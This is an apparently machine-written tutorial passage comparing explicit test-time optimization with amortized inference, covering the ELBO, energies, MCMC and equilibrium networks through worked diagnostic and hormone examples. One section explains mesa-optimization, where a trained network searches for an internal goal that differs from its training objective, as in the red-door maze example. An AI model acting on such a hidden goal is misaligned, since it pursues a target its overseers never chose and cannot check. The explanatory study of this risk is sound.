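# Explicit test-time optimization of a fixed objective versus learned internal optimization

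## What separates optimizing a written objective from running a learned optimizer?

Most current AI systems are built on neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a network, people choose a measure of error and feed the network many examples, and an automatic procedure called gradient descent slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the error. Test time, also called inference time, is when people use the trained system, and its weights normally stay fixed.

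A system can get from an input to an answer at test time in two broad ways. In explicit optimization, designers choose an objective, which is a function that scores candidate answers, and a solver, which is a procedure that looks for a candidate with a good score. Running the system means running the solver, and the designers can identify the objective. The alternative is to pass the input through a trained network once and use its output. The network may not search at all, or it may, at least in principle, have learned to search within its intermediate calculations, toward a target that nobody chose. People who work on AI safety care about the difference because a written target looks easier to check than one encoded in a network's weights, though there is disagreement about how much that advantage is worth.

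### Objective, solver and starting point

A test-time computation can be divided into three parts: the objective, the solver, and the solver's starting point. Each part can be written by hand or learned in training.

A hand-specified objective is a formula that people wrote, with no learned parts. A learned objective is the score that a trained network gives a candidate answer. Solvers can also be written by hand or learned. Trying every candidate and running gradient descent on the answer (as opposed to the weights) are both hand-written solvers, but a network can also learn the update rule. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes systems in which a recurrent network, one that carries a memory from step to step, receives the objective's gradient and outputs the next candidate.

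The starting point can determine which answer a solver reaches if it moves in small steps, but not if it visits every candidate. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, note that when the scoring landscape has many valleys, a step-by-step solver may never reach the lowest one, and the valley it ends in depends on where it began. Designers can start from random noise or train the starting point too.

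### One patient, two routes to a diagnosis

Suppose a patient is coughing up blood. The doctor considers three diagnoses, exactly one of which is true. The numbers below are invented.

| Diagnosis | Share of patients | Chance of cough | Chance of blood | Product | Energy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.00810 | 4.82 | 53% |
| Pneumonia | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.00405 | 5.51 | 26% |
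| Tuberculosis | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.00320 | 5.74 | 21% |

The objective is the product of how common the disease is and how often it causes each finding. By Bayes' rule, dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the posterior, the probability of each hidden cause given the findings. The energy column expresses the same product as its negative natural logarithm. An energy is a number assigned to each candidate answer, with lower values meaning the answer is more compatible with the input. The formula p = exp(−E)/Z, which Dai and Du take as their starting point, converts energies back to probabilities, where E is the energy and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Picking the single best diagnosis does not require Z, because it is the same for every candidate.

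The doctor can inspect and correct every part of this procedure. If an outbreak raises the share of patients with tuberculosis to 10% and the share with bronchitis falls to 81%, the doctor changes those two numbers, and the posterior probability of tuberculosis rises from 21% to 74%.

Real models of this kind are much harder to solve. QMR-DT, a probabilistic version of a diagnostic system called Quick Medical Reference, covers about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. A patient can have several diseases at once, so there are roughly 2^600 candidate combinations. Under the model's central formula, the "noisy-OR", a finding is absent only if every possible cause fails to produce it. If disease j on its own would cause the finding with probability q_j, and causes outside the model would do so with probability q_0, then the finding is absent with probability (1 − q_0) × (1 − q_1) × (1 − q_2) and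 so on over the diseases the patient has. Scoring one combination is quick, but there are too many to sum one by one, and the running time of exact methods grows exponentially with the number of positive findings. In *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network*, first published in 1999, Jaakkola and Jordan (2011) estimated that an exact algorithm built for this model would need 50 years on average for a standard set of difficult cases, on the computers of the time. So a written objective can be clear and still have no practical exact solver.

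The other route is to train a network to output the posterior directly. Walecki, Buchard and colleagues (2018) did this at Babylon Health in *Universal Marginalizer for Amortised Inference and Embedding of Generative Models*, using a medical model of about 1,200 variables that experts had helped design. They drew simulated patients from the model, hid a random part of each record, and trained the network to fill in what was missing. Training took about 300 billion samples and six days on one graphics processor. A single pass through the trained network then estimated the probability of every disease, given any set of known findings.

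A well-trained network of this sort would return something close to 53%, 26% and 21% for the patient above, though nobody designed it to compute the products in the table. The formula shaped the weights during training but is absent at test time. In the outbreak, someone would have to generate new patients and train the network again, because there is no number to edit.

This is called amortized inference because a large amount of computation, done once in training, is spread over many later problems. In *Amortized Bayesian Inference on Multilevel Models of Arbitrary Structure* (2026), training took about 12 hours, after which each new problem took about 4 seconds, compared with about 35 minutes for a standard sampler. At those rates, the trained network takes less total time than the sampler after about 21 problems, even counting training. Amos reports a larger speedup, in which a network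 handled a batch of 1,024 small problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

Using a learned optimizer means giving up any assurance on unfamiliar cases. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) states that the approximation is valid only over the range of cases that the training simulator covered. Even inside that range, Walecki and colleagues did not claim that their network's estimates were unbiased. They recommended using its output as a guide for where to draw candidate explanations, then reweighting those candidates with the original formula. On a synthetic model with 798 variables, a million samples drawn this way gave an average error of 0.004, compared with 0.012 without the network.

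That hybrid is typical. Amos calls a model "fully amortized" if it never uses the objective after training and "semi-amortized" if it does. In AI safety the more common terms are direct and amortized optimization, which come from Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A direct optimizer works out a solution to each new problem as it arises, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. An amortized optimizer learns a mapping from problems to solutions and then applies it. Millidge thinks the two differ in their safety properties, and notes that nearly all modern machine learning is amortized and that successful direct systems usually start their search from a learned guess.

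### What counts as an optimizer

"Direct" and "amortized" describe how people set a system up, not what a trained network does internally. The standard vocabulary for a network's internal behavior comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents.

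Whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, so behavior alone cannot establish it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no search and represents no goal. The person who designed the cap did the optimizing. Similarly, a network that labels images well is the product of an optimization process but need not perform any optimization itself.

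The table of three diagnoses, together with the rule "compute all three and take the best", minimally satisfies the definition because it has a list to search and an explicit score. The one-pass network probably does not, but it could. Training might have produced layers that hold several candidate diseases, score them against the findings and keep the best one. Two networks could give the same diagnosis for every patient even if only one of them searches this way, so their diagnoses alone can't show which one does.

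Any system's outputs minimize some function, so finding such a function is not evidence of internal search. Dai and Du show that an ordinary network f can count as an energy-based model if the energy is the squared distance between a candidate answer y and f(x), since the minimum is then at y = f(x). This is a useful way to connect different methods, but it doesn't show that the network searches for its answer. Hubinger and colleagues make the same observation about a bottle cap, which perfectly "optimizes" the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

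The base objective is the criterion that training uses to choose among possible networks. For the network of Walecki and colleagues, it was a penalty for giving low probability to the facts hidden from the network. If a trained network is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word that they use as the opposite of "meta"), and they call the criterion it uses in its own search the mesa-objective. No programmer specifies the mesa-objective. Training selects for good results on the training examples, so it can select any internal target that produces them.

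The base objective and the mesa-objective can therefore differ. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" produce identical scores. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to seek red would navigate skillfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

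The definition leaves some cases unclear. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" existed, and that this, along with the difficulty of reading a network's internals, would make it hard to tell whether a given model was one. The phrase "learned optimizer" is also ambiguous. In much of machine learning it means an update rule that people train on purpose, like the recurrent network that Amos describes. Hubinger and colleagues set that case aside and focus on search that appears because it helps with some other task, whether or not anyone wanted it.

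### Fixed does not mean written

An energy-based model here means a trained network that scores candidates, paired with a solver that searches for low scores. A deep equilibrium network applies one learned function repeatedly until its output stops changing.

| System | Objective at test time | Solver | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian inference in a hand-built model | Written | Written: sums over every candidate | Not needed |
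| Energy-based model | Learned | Written: enumeration, gradient steps or random sampling | Usually written, sometimes learned |
| Deep equilibrium network | None stated; the function to repeat is learned | Written: repeat until nothing changes | Usually written, sometimes learned |
| Learned optimizer (an update rule trained on purpose) | Supplied from outside, often written | Learned | Written or learned |
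| Ordinary feedforward network | None stated | None designed; one pass through learned weights | Not needed |

Only exact inference in a hand-built model has nothing learned in it, though even a "written" model can take some of its numbers from data. According to *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (2013), the disease frequencies in QMR-DT came from records of about 192,000 hospital patients discharged in 1984. People still chose what to count and where each count went in the model, which is very different from training a network.

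In an energy-based model, people specify a training procedure, which produces the scoring network used as the objective. That network is as opaque as any other. Arguments tend to go wrong by treating the objective as something people specified, because it is fixed at test time, the solver cannot alter it, and anyone can evaluate it on any candidate. But the weights of an ordinary feedforward network are also fixed at test time, so being fixed does not set an energy-based model apart. Hubinger and colleagues recognize that even the objective used in training can be learned. They write that practitioners control the base objective "either by specifying the loss function directly or training a model for it".

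A recent diagnostic system shows how much the two ideas can differ. *ProbMedTOD* (Saley, Gurnani and colleagues, 2026) builds a model much like QMR-DT, with the same noisy-OR formula, but uses a language model to fill it in. The language model listed symptoms and risk factors from clinical notes, decided which ones to connect to which diseases, and estimated nearly all of the probabilities. The researchers set one value themselves, a 0.001 chance that a symptom appears for no modeled reason. For a patient with a three-week cough and some blood, the system gives tuberculosis a probability of 89%, and bronchitis and pneumonia 5% each.

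People wrote the formula, and a trained network supplied its numbers. The result is still easier to check than a learned energy, because each number has a label. In the published example, the probability that pneumonia causes coughing up blood is 90.4%, the same as for coughing. That looks far too high, and may be a slip in the example or an error in the model, but a doctor can see it and object. If a network had absorbed the same mistake into its weights, the doctor would have nothing to object to until it produced a bad diagnosis. Whether people can read an objective, whether they wrote it, and whether it stays fixed are therefore separate questions.

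Much of the case for explicit optimization depends on which of these properties a given system has. Two questions remain. The first is whether explicit optimization is safe by construction, meaning that some safety property follows from the design whatever the trained weights contain. The second is where the distinction between the two kinds of system becomes unclear, since training can supply the objective, the solver, the starting point, or an unintended search.

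## How do gradient steps on an evidence bound or an energy produce an answer?

The doctor in the earlier example could list three diagnoses and score each one. If the hidden quantity can take any value on a continuous scale, or consists of fifty such values, nobody can list every candidate. A solver can instead start from a rough guess, compute which small change would improve the guess's score fastest, make that change, and repeat.

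### The evidence lower bound

Let x be the observation and z the hidden quantity. A probabilistic model gives the joint probability p(x, z) of every combination. The posterior is p(z | x) = p(x, z)/p(x), where the evidence, p(x), is the sum or integral of p(x, z) over all values of z. Computing the evidence is usually impractical. Variational inference avoids this by choosing a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and looking for the member q(z) closest to the posterior.

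To measure closeness, take logarithms in the definition of the posterior. For every z,

log p(x) = log p(x, z) − log p(z | x).

The left side does not depend on z, so averaging over values of z drawn from q leaves it unchanged. Adding and subtracting log q(z) inside the average, written E_q, gives

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z)] + E_q[log q(z) − log p(z | x)].

The first average is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between q and the posterior, a measure of mismatch that is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So

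ELBO = log p(x) − KL(q ‖ posterior).

The KL divergence contains the unknown posterior, so a solver cannot compute it directly, but the ELBO needs only q and the model's formula. Since log p(x) does not depend on q, raising the ELBO by changing q lowers the KL divergence by the same amount. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) also write the ELBO as how well values drawn from q explain the observation, minus how far q is from the prior, the distribution of z before anyone observes x.

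### Two steps toward a known answer

Suppose z is a patient's level of some hormone, on a scale where the population has mean 0 and variance 1. A blood test reads z plus random error with variance 1, and the reading is x = 2. The exact posterior is a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1/2, and the exact log evidence is −½ log(4π) − 1, or about −2.266.

Suppose a trained network outputs a Gaussian with the right variance but a mean of 0.6. The KL divergence between Gaussians with variance 1/2 and means m and 1 is (m − 1)², so the network's guess leaves a gap of 0.16.

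The solver is not given the right answer, but it can compute the slope of the ELBO with respect to the mean m, which is (2 − m) − m. The first term pulls the mean toward the test reading, and the second toward the population average. At m = 0.6 the slope is 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8, so a step size of 0.25 raises the mean by 0.2, from 0.6 to 0.8.

| Steps taken | Mean | Slope | ELBO | Gap to log evidence |
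|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | −2.426 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −2.306 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −2.276 | 0.01 |

At this step size, each step halves the distance to the right mean and cuts the gap to a quarter. A step size of 0.5 would reach the answer in one step, while a step size of 1 would make the mean alternate between 0.6 and 1.4 forever.

### The same steps on an energy

The example can also be written with an energy. Let E(z) = −log p(x, z), with x held at 2. The posterior is then exp(−E(z))/Z, and the constant Z is the evidence itself, about 0.104. To find the single most probable z, a solver repeats the update

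z ← z − α × (slope of E at z),

where α is the step size. Here E(z) is z² − 2z plus a constant, so its slope is 2z − 2. Starting from 0.6 with α = 0.25, the solver again visits 0.8 and 0.9. As with the three diagnoses, it never needs Z.

Descending the energy gives a single number, 1, without the uncertainty around it. Maximizing the ELBO also gives the uncertainty, because the ELBO is the entropy of q, which measures how spread out q is, minus the average energy under q. The energy term alone would shrink the variance to zero, but entropy increases with variance, and the two terms balance at a variance of 1/2.

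In an energy-based model, a trained network computes the energy E(x, y) of an input x and a candidate answer y. To predict an answer, the solver holds x fixed, starts from some y, and repeats y ← y − α∇_y E(x, y), where α is the step size and ∇_y E is the gradient of the energy with respect to the answer. Energy-Based Transformers make predictions this way. Sampling methods such as Langevin dynamics also add random noise to each step, to draw from the distribution that E defines instead of settling at one of its peaks.

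A practical advantage of energies is that people can add them together at test time. In Dai and Du's example, an engineer starts with an energy for plausible robot movements and adds one for the destination and another for obstacles, without training a new predictor for that combination. They caution that success depends on the accuracy and relative scales of the parts, and on whether a solver can handle the sum.

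### How much a one-pass guess loses

The gap of 0.16 came entirely from the network, because the true posterior was a Gaussian and the network could have output it. Usually the posterior has a more complicated shape than anything in the chosen family, so even the best q in the family has an ELBO below the log evidence. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, call this difference the approximation gap. They call the further difference, between the ELBO of the best q and the ELBO of the q that the network outputs, the amortization gap.

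They measured both in variational autoencoders, which are pairs of networks trained together on the ELBO. The encoder turns an image x into a guess q(z), and the decoder, which is part of the model p(x, z), turns z back into an image. After training, they froze the decoder and ignored the encoder. For each image, they started q at the prior and improved its mean and variance by gradient steps until the ELBO stopped rising. They then compared the result with the encoder's guess to get the amortization gap.

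Calculating the approximation gap also required the log evidence, which they estimated with two computationally intensive sampling methods, taking the higher result. On simulated data, where they could also compute an upper bound, the upper and lower estimates agreed to within 0.1 nats (units of natural logarithm) on the two simpler datasets and 1 nat on the third. The results below are for Gaussian guesses, averaged over 1,000 training images for the first two datasets and 100 for the last.

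| Dataset | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, reduced to 3 bits per pixel) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

On the hardest dataset, the encoder's imprecision accounted for over 70% of the total loss. That figure is probably conservative in one respect, because if the image-by-image optimization stopped short of the best q, the true amortization gap is larger than the measured one. The networks were small, though, and the sizes of the gaps are specific to them.

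A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap on Fashion-MNIST from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. But Cremer and colleagues also found that encoders overfit more than decoders, so a large encoder could be accurate on training images and noticeably worse on new ones. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that an overly flexible inference network harms generalization, so limiting its capacity can help. In some cases the network's design matters more than its size. *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes* (2026) traces much of the gap in one family of models to the way the network averages its data points. In its experiments, the gap shrank roughly as n^−1.75 with a richer summary and n^−0.81 with plain averaging, where n is the number of data points.

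The decoder also adapts to the kind of guess used in training. When Cremer and colleagues trained an MNIST model with Gaussian guesses, switching to a more flexible family afterwards raised the best achievable ELBO by only 0.43 nats. For a model trained with the flexible family, restricting q to Gaussians lowered the best achievable ELBO by about 23 nats. Training with Gaussian guesses had produced a decoder whose true posteriors were close to Gaussian. A small approximation gap can therefore mean that training has shaped the model to suit the solver, so it is weak evidence that the model describes the data well.

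### Starting from the network's guess

Semi-amortized inference starts from the network's guess and takes gradient steps on the ELBO for the particular input. *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders* (Kim, Wiseman and colleagues, 2018) trains the whole procedure as one system. The encoder outputs the starting parameters of q, the solver takes K gradient steps, and training adjusts both encoder and decoder to improve the ELBO after the last step. Training through the solver in this way requires computing how a change in the starting guess would alter every later step.

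Their cleanest test used short artificial sequences from a known generator, so better results could come only from better inference. The true average negative log probability of the data was about 19.63 nats. A plain encoder gave a bound of 21.77, and 20 gradient steps from a random start gave 22.33. The semi-amortized version, also with 20 steps, gave 20.13, removing about three quarters of the plain encoder's excess over the true value.

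They then modeled questions and answers from Yahoo, using perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better).

| Method | Perplexity | KL between q and prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with no hidden z | 61.6 | n/a |
| Encoder only | at most 62.5 | 0.01 |
| 40 gradient steps from a random start | at most 62.2 | 1.01 |
| Encoder plus 20 steps, trained separately | at most 62.7 | 7.80 |
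| Encoder plus 20 steps, trained through the solver | at most 60.4 | 7.19 |

The last column shows a problem called posterior collapse. With only an encoder, q barely differed from the prior, so z carried almost no information about the text and the decoder worked as an ordinary language model. Training through the solver avoided this, but improved perplexity only modestly over the ordinary language model. On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters, the gain was smaller still, from 90.43 nats for the encoder alone to 90.05.

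Most of the gain came from training the decoder together with the gradient steps, rather than from searching harder at test time. When Kim and colleagues gave 40 gradient steps at test time to a model trained with only an encoder, its perplexity fell by just 0.4. The jointly trained model did not improve further when it took more steps at test time than in training. Unless the size of the gradients was limited, training came to rely on the steps so heavily that the encoder's guesses were poor. The method also takes a lot of compute, because every training step has to run gradients through the decoder many times.

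### When the update rule is learned too

Kim and colleagues kept a hand-written solver, gradient ascent with momentum. Marino and colleagues replaced it with a learned update rule, like those Amos describes, in which a network takes the current parameters of q and the gradient of the ELBO and outputs the next parameters. Plain gradient ascent is a special case. In the hormone example, a trained update network might learn to move from 0.6 to 1 in one large step.

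The network was trained over 16 steps but stayed stable for hundreds. On new MNIST images it reached better ELBO values faster than standard optimizers, even though they also used information from earlier steps. Models trained with it also did better than those with one-pass encoders. On a collection of news articles, for example, perplexity fell from 323 to 285. Another version of the network received the mismatches behind the gradient instead of the gradient itself. In the hormone example, these are the 1.4 between the guess and the reading and the 0.6 between the guess and the population average. This version did better when only a few steps were available.

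These results show that training can produce a good solver for a given objective. However, the design of a learned update doesn't guarantee improvement, and the update could make the guess worse on an unfamiliar input. With a smooth ELBO, by contrast, a small enough gradient step raises the bound unless the gradient is already zero. A designer could still use the ELBO to check each learned update and reject any that lowers the bound, but this would add a written rule to the learned one.

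### Refinement in recent systems

Recent work uses the same ideas in larger or more specialized models. *ELPAC* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of Alzheimer's disease built from the records of 7,501 people, most of them measured only once. The model's encoder estimates a new patient's disease subtype and stage in one pass.

Other systems refine the one-pass guess, for a reason that has changed little since 2018. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) notes that a network trained for good average performance may be imprecise for the one observation a scientist cares about, so it refines the network's output with random sampling. *PriorGuide* (2025) also finds that extra sampling steps at test time generally improve accuracy.

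Some language models skip the encoder. In *Scalable Language Models with Posterior Inference of Latent Thought Vectors*, Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attach hidden vectors to each passage of text and find them at test time by gradient steps on the ELBO, typically 16. The decoder attends to only the previous 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the vectors have to carry information about the rest of the passage. When the researchers tried an encoder instead, they got severe posterior collapse. One of their models had 6.7% as many weights as GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model, and used similar training computation per token, but reached a lower perplexity (10.95 versus 11.5). This is promising for small models but weak evidence about models of current size. *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) applies the same 16-step procedure to mathematics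 problems.

Kong and colleagues also describe the side effect that Cremer and colleagues measured, in which the decoder drifts away from the best fit to the data so that a few solver steps are enough. They warn that too many steps can make q overconfident about the training text. Optimizing the ELBO further therefore always brings q closer to the posterior of a fixed model, but it does not always improve the system as a whole.

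Other researchers start with explicit optimization and amortize only the slowest part. *Fast and Robust Likelihood-Guided Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Amortized Variational Inference* (2026) reconstructs images from incomplete or damaged measurements. Existing methods solve a small optimization problem at each stage of the reconstruction. The new method trains a network to solve these problems, but at test time it still uses the formula for how the measurement arose. The stated aim is to save computation without losing robustness on inputs unlike the training data.

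### What the bound guarantees

The inequality ELBO ≤ log p(x) holds for every q, even one from a bad network or a random guess. A designer who distrusts the encoder can therefore still use its output as a starting point and measure progress from there. When the ELBO in the hormone example rose from −2.426 to −2.306, the KL divergence to the posterior fell by exactly 0.12. We can calculate that decrease without knowing the posterior.

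The remaining distance is harder to find because it requires the log evidence. In the example, someone who does not know that the limit is −2.266 cannot tell from a value of −2.306 or −2.276 how much improvement remains. In large models the ELBO is also estimated from random draws of z, so small changes between steps may be noise. An energy gives a similar but weaker measure. A drop in energy shows how much more probable the new answer is than the old one under the model, but not how far away the best answer is.

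Gradient steps move the estimate toward the posterior mean under the model, which can be wrong if the model is wrong. Suppose the blood test is less reliable than the model assumes, with an error variance of 4 instead of 1, so the correct posterior mean is 0.4. The solver still climbs from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.9. Its ELBO rises at every step while the estimate moves further from 0.4, so the network's unrefined guess of 0.6 was the best of the three. A doctor could question the variance in this model because it is a labeled number. In a trained decoder or a learned energy, the same error would be hidden in the weights, and the ELBO would not reveal it.

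The solver can also settle in the wrong valley if the landscape has several. Marino and colleagues note that maximizing the ELBO is in general a non-convex problem, so this can happen there too. Suppose the blood test responds to the square of z, so that a level far below average looks the same as one far above. For a reading of 2, the energy has two equally deep valleys, near z = 1.22 and z = −1.22. Gradient steps from 0.6 lead to the first, and steps from −0.6 lead to the second. If the population average were slightly above zero, the positive answer would be more probable, but a solver that started at −0.6 would still settle on the negative one. The slope is zero at both answers, so we can't tell which one the solver found by checking that it has converged.

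## What do MCMC and fixed-point iteration optimize, if anything?

Gradient steps on an ELBO or an energy improve a score and stop where no small change would improve it further. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), by contrast, is a family of random walks that visit each candidate answer in proportion to its probability, so a walk that is working correctly will regularly move from a more probable answer to a less probable one. Fixed-point iteration applies the same function repeatedly until its output stops changing, and there may be no score that it improves.

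### Sampling in proportion to probability

Metropolis-Hastings is the general recipe for MCMC. From the current candidate x, the solver draws a proposal x′ from some distribution q(x′ | x) and moves there with probability

α(x, x′) = min{1, p(x′) q(x | x′) / (p(x) q(x′ | x))}.

Otherwise it stays at x for another step. Since p(x′)/p(x) = exp(E(x) − E(x′)), the constant Z cancels, and the solver needs only the difference between the two energies.

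Suppose each step for the patient coughing up blood proposes one of the other two diagnoses with equal probability, so the q terms cancel. The solver then accepts a move from bronchitis to pneumonia with probability 0.00405/0.00810 = 0.5, the ratio of their products in the earlier table, and always accepts the reverse move.

This rule gives the right long-run distribution because it satisfies detailed balance. For any two candidates x and x′, the probability of being at x and moving to x′ equals the probability of being at x′ and moving to x. The first probability is p(x) q(x′ | x) α(x, x′), which equals the smaller of p(x) q(x′ | x) and p(x′) q(x | x′) and so stays the same if x and x′ are swapped. In the example, the probability of being at bronchitis and moving to pneumonia is 0.528 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.132, and the probability of the reverse is 0.264 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.132. If a large group of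 walkers already matches the posterior, equal numbers move in each direction, so the group continues to match it.

The crowd gets there from any start if the walk can also reach every candidate from every other and does not cycle through them with a fixed period. The example meets both conditions. The table follows a crowd that starts entirely at tuberculosis.

| Steps | Bronchitis | Pneumonia | Tuberculosis | KL divergence from posterior |
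|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.57 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.29 |
| 2 | 52.6% | 17.7% | 29.6% | 0.03 |
| Long run | 52.8% | 26.4% | 20.8% | 0 |

The KL divergence in the last column never rises in any chain of this kind, so MCMC does optimize something. But the KL divergence is a property of the distribution of all the walkers, and a single walker's energy can rise or fall. It rises from 4.82 to 5.74 whenever the walker moves from bronchitis to tuberculosis. *Are We Really Learning the Score Function?* (Vuong, McCann and colleagues, 2025) recounts a continuous version of the KL result by Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto. The distribution of randomly diffusing particles follows the steepest descent of a free energy, which is the average energy minus the entropy. This free energy is the negative ELBO, so the distribution of walkers minimizes the same quantity as variational inference,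 without being confined to a simple family of distributions.

A single MCMC draw will give tuberculosis as the diagnosis about one time in five, even though bronchitis is the most probable diagnosis. An energy minimizer would return bronchitis every time. This difference matters for safety when the energy is learned.

### Langevin steps and slow mixing

Random proposals work badly when the answer has many continuous components, because nearly all of them make it worse. Langevin dynamics uses the gradient as a guide and adds noise:

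x ← x − η∇E(x) + √(2η) ξ,

where η is the step size and ξ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise. In the hormone example, gradient steps without noise closed in on 1. With noise the solver never settles, and in the long run its values scatter around 1.

The scatter should have the posterior's variance of 1/2, but for this energy its long-run variance is 1/(2(1 − η)), which is 0.667 at η = 0.25 and 0.505 at η = 0.01. As Dai and Du explain, the update samples exactly only as the step size approaches zero, but treating each update as a Metropolis-Hastings proposal removes the bias at any step size. Many methods for training energies skip this correction and run a fixed number of steps.

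The correction can matter a great deal at larger step sizes. *Metropolis-Adjusted Diffusion Models* (Lam, Farghly and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a pretrained image generator that used Langevin steps to clean up its intermediate images. The paper measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). Without the correction, FID rose from 1.97 at a small step size to 7.27 at four times that size and 27.03 at eight times. With the correction, it was 1.97 at the small step size and 1.99 at both larger ones.

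The other main limitation, which no accept-or-reject rule removes, is that the guarantee applies only in the long run. Lam and colleagues note that Langevin-type methods need more steps as the target becomes more ill-conditioned (much narrower in some directions than in others), with or without the correction. Separate valleys are a worse problem, although in the earlier example, where the blood test responded to the square of the hormone level, the ridge between the valleys near 1.22 and −1.22 is low and a random walk crosses it often.

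If the test is more precise, with an error variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the valleys move to about 1.41 and −1.41, and the probability density is lower at the top of the ridge than on the valley floors by a factor of about e^199. A walk that takes small steps from a positive start will never cross in practice. Its average settles near 1.41, and later stretches of the walk agree with earlier ones, as do other walks from positive starts. The walk appears to have converged, although it has missed half of the probability. A proposal that flips the sign of z would fix this, but someone would have to suspect a second valley before adding it.

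### Repeating a function until nothing changes

Shaojie Bai, Zico Kolter and Vladlen Koltun introduced deep equilibrium models in 2019. An ordinary deep network passes its input through many layers, each with its own weights. A deep equilibrium model has a single layer f(z, x), where x is the input and z is the internal state, and the state it uses is a solution of

z = f(z, x).

A solver can look for the equilibrium z by applying f repeatedly or by using a faster root-finding method on f(z, x) − z = 0. Training adjusts the weights so that the equilibrium leads to the right output on the training examples.

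At test time, the only criterion is that f stops changing z. One could call the size of the residual, f(z, x) − z, an objective, but it doesn't measure how useful the answer is. For example, the equation z = z² has two solutions, 0 and 1. Starting from 0.9, repeated squaring gives 0.81, 0.66 and 0.43 and converges to 0, while Newton's method, a standard root finder, goes to 1.0125 and then converges to 1. Both solutions have a residual of zero, so the equation gives no reason to prefer either.

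If f shrinks the distance between any two points by at least some fixed factor, it has exactly one equilibrium, and applying f repeatedly converges to it from any starting point. The quality of that equilibrium as an answer still depends on how f was trained.

### When an update is the gradient of something

Gradient descent is itself a fixed-point iteration, with f(z) = z − α∇E(z), and it stops changing z where the gradient is zero. However, only some functions f have a corresponding energy E.

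The update is the vector f(z) − z, and its Jacobian is the matrix showing how each component of the update changes with each component of z. If the update is the negative gradient of an energy, the entry in row i and column j is minus the second derivative of the energy with respect to z_i and z_j. The order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth energy, so the Jacobian must be symmetric. Conversely, by a form of Poincaré's lemma, a smooth update with a symmetric Jacobian is the negative gradient of some energy on any region where straight lines from one central point reach every other point without leaving the region. *Composition and Control with Distilled Energy Diffusion Models and Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) uses this result to test whether a learned field is a gradient.

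Consider f(z) = Az with A = [[0, −0.5], [0.5, 0]]. Starting from (1, 0), the solver visits (0, 0.5), (−0.25, 0), (0, −0.125) and (0.0625, 0). Each step turns the point by 90 degrees and halves its distance from the origin, so the solver converges to (0, 0). The update is Az − z, and its Jacobian is [[−1, −0.5], [0.5, −1]]. The off-diagonal entries differ, so the update is not the gradient of any function.

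The update is not the negative gradient of any energy. If it were, the total descent between two points would be the same by every route, as it is on a hillside. But adding up the update from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) gives a descent of π/2 along the upper half of the unit circle and −π/2 along the lower half, so (−1, 0) would need both lower and higher energy than (1, 0).

The solver's distance from the endpoint, here (0, 0), falls at every step, but nobody can write down that distance function without knowing the endpoint. With f(z) = Az + b, where b depends on the input, each input has a different endpoint, and the solver's job is to find it. Saying that the solver minimizes this distance is therefore as uninformative as saying that a bottle cap optimizes for behaving like a bottle cap. The size of the residual also halves at each step, and a designer can compute it without knowing the endpoint,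 but it is just the quantity that the stopping rule checks.

A designer can guarantee a unique equilibrium without an energy function. In the monotone equilibrium networks that Ezra Winston and Zico Kolter introduced in 2020, the symmetric part of I − W must be positive definite, where W is the layer's weight matrix and I is the identity matrix. With suitable activation functions, this ensures exactly one equilibrium. The condition doesn't restrict the antisymmetric part of W, which causes rotation. The matrix A meets the condition because its symmetric part is zero, so the symmetric part of I − A is I.

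### Networks with an energy built in

Hopfield networks have an energy because of a restriction on their weights. Each unit has the value +1 or −1 and repeatedly takes the sign of its input, which is a weighted sum of the other units' values plus a constant. If the weight from unit i to unit j always equals the weight from j to i, the network has the energy

E(x) = −½ xᵀWx − xᵀb,

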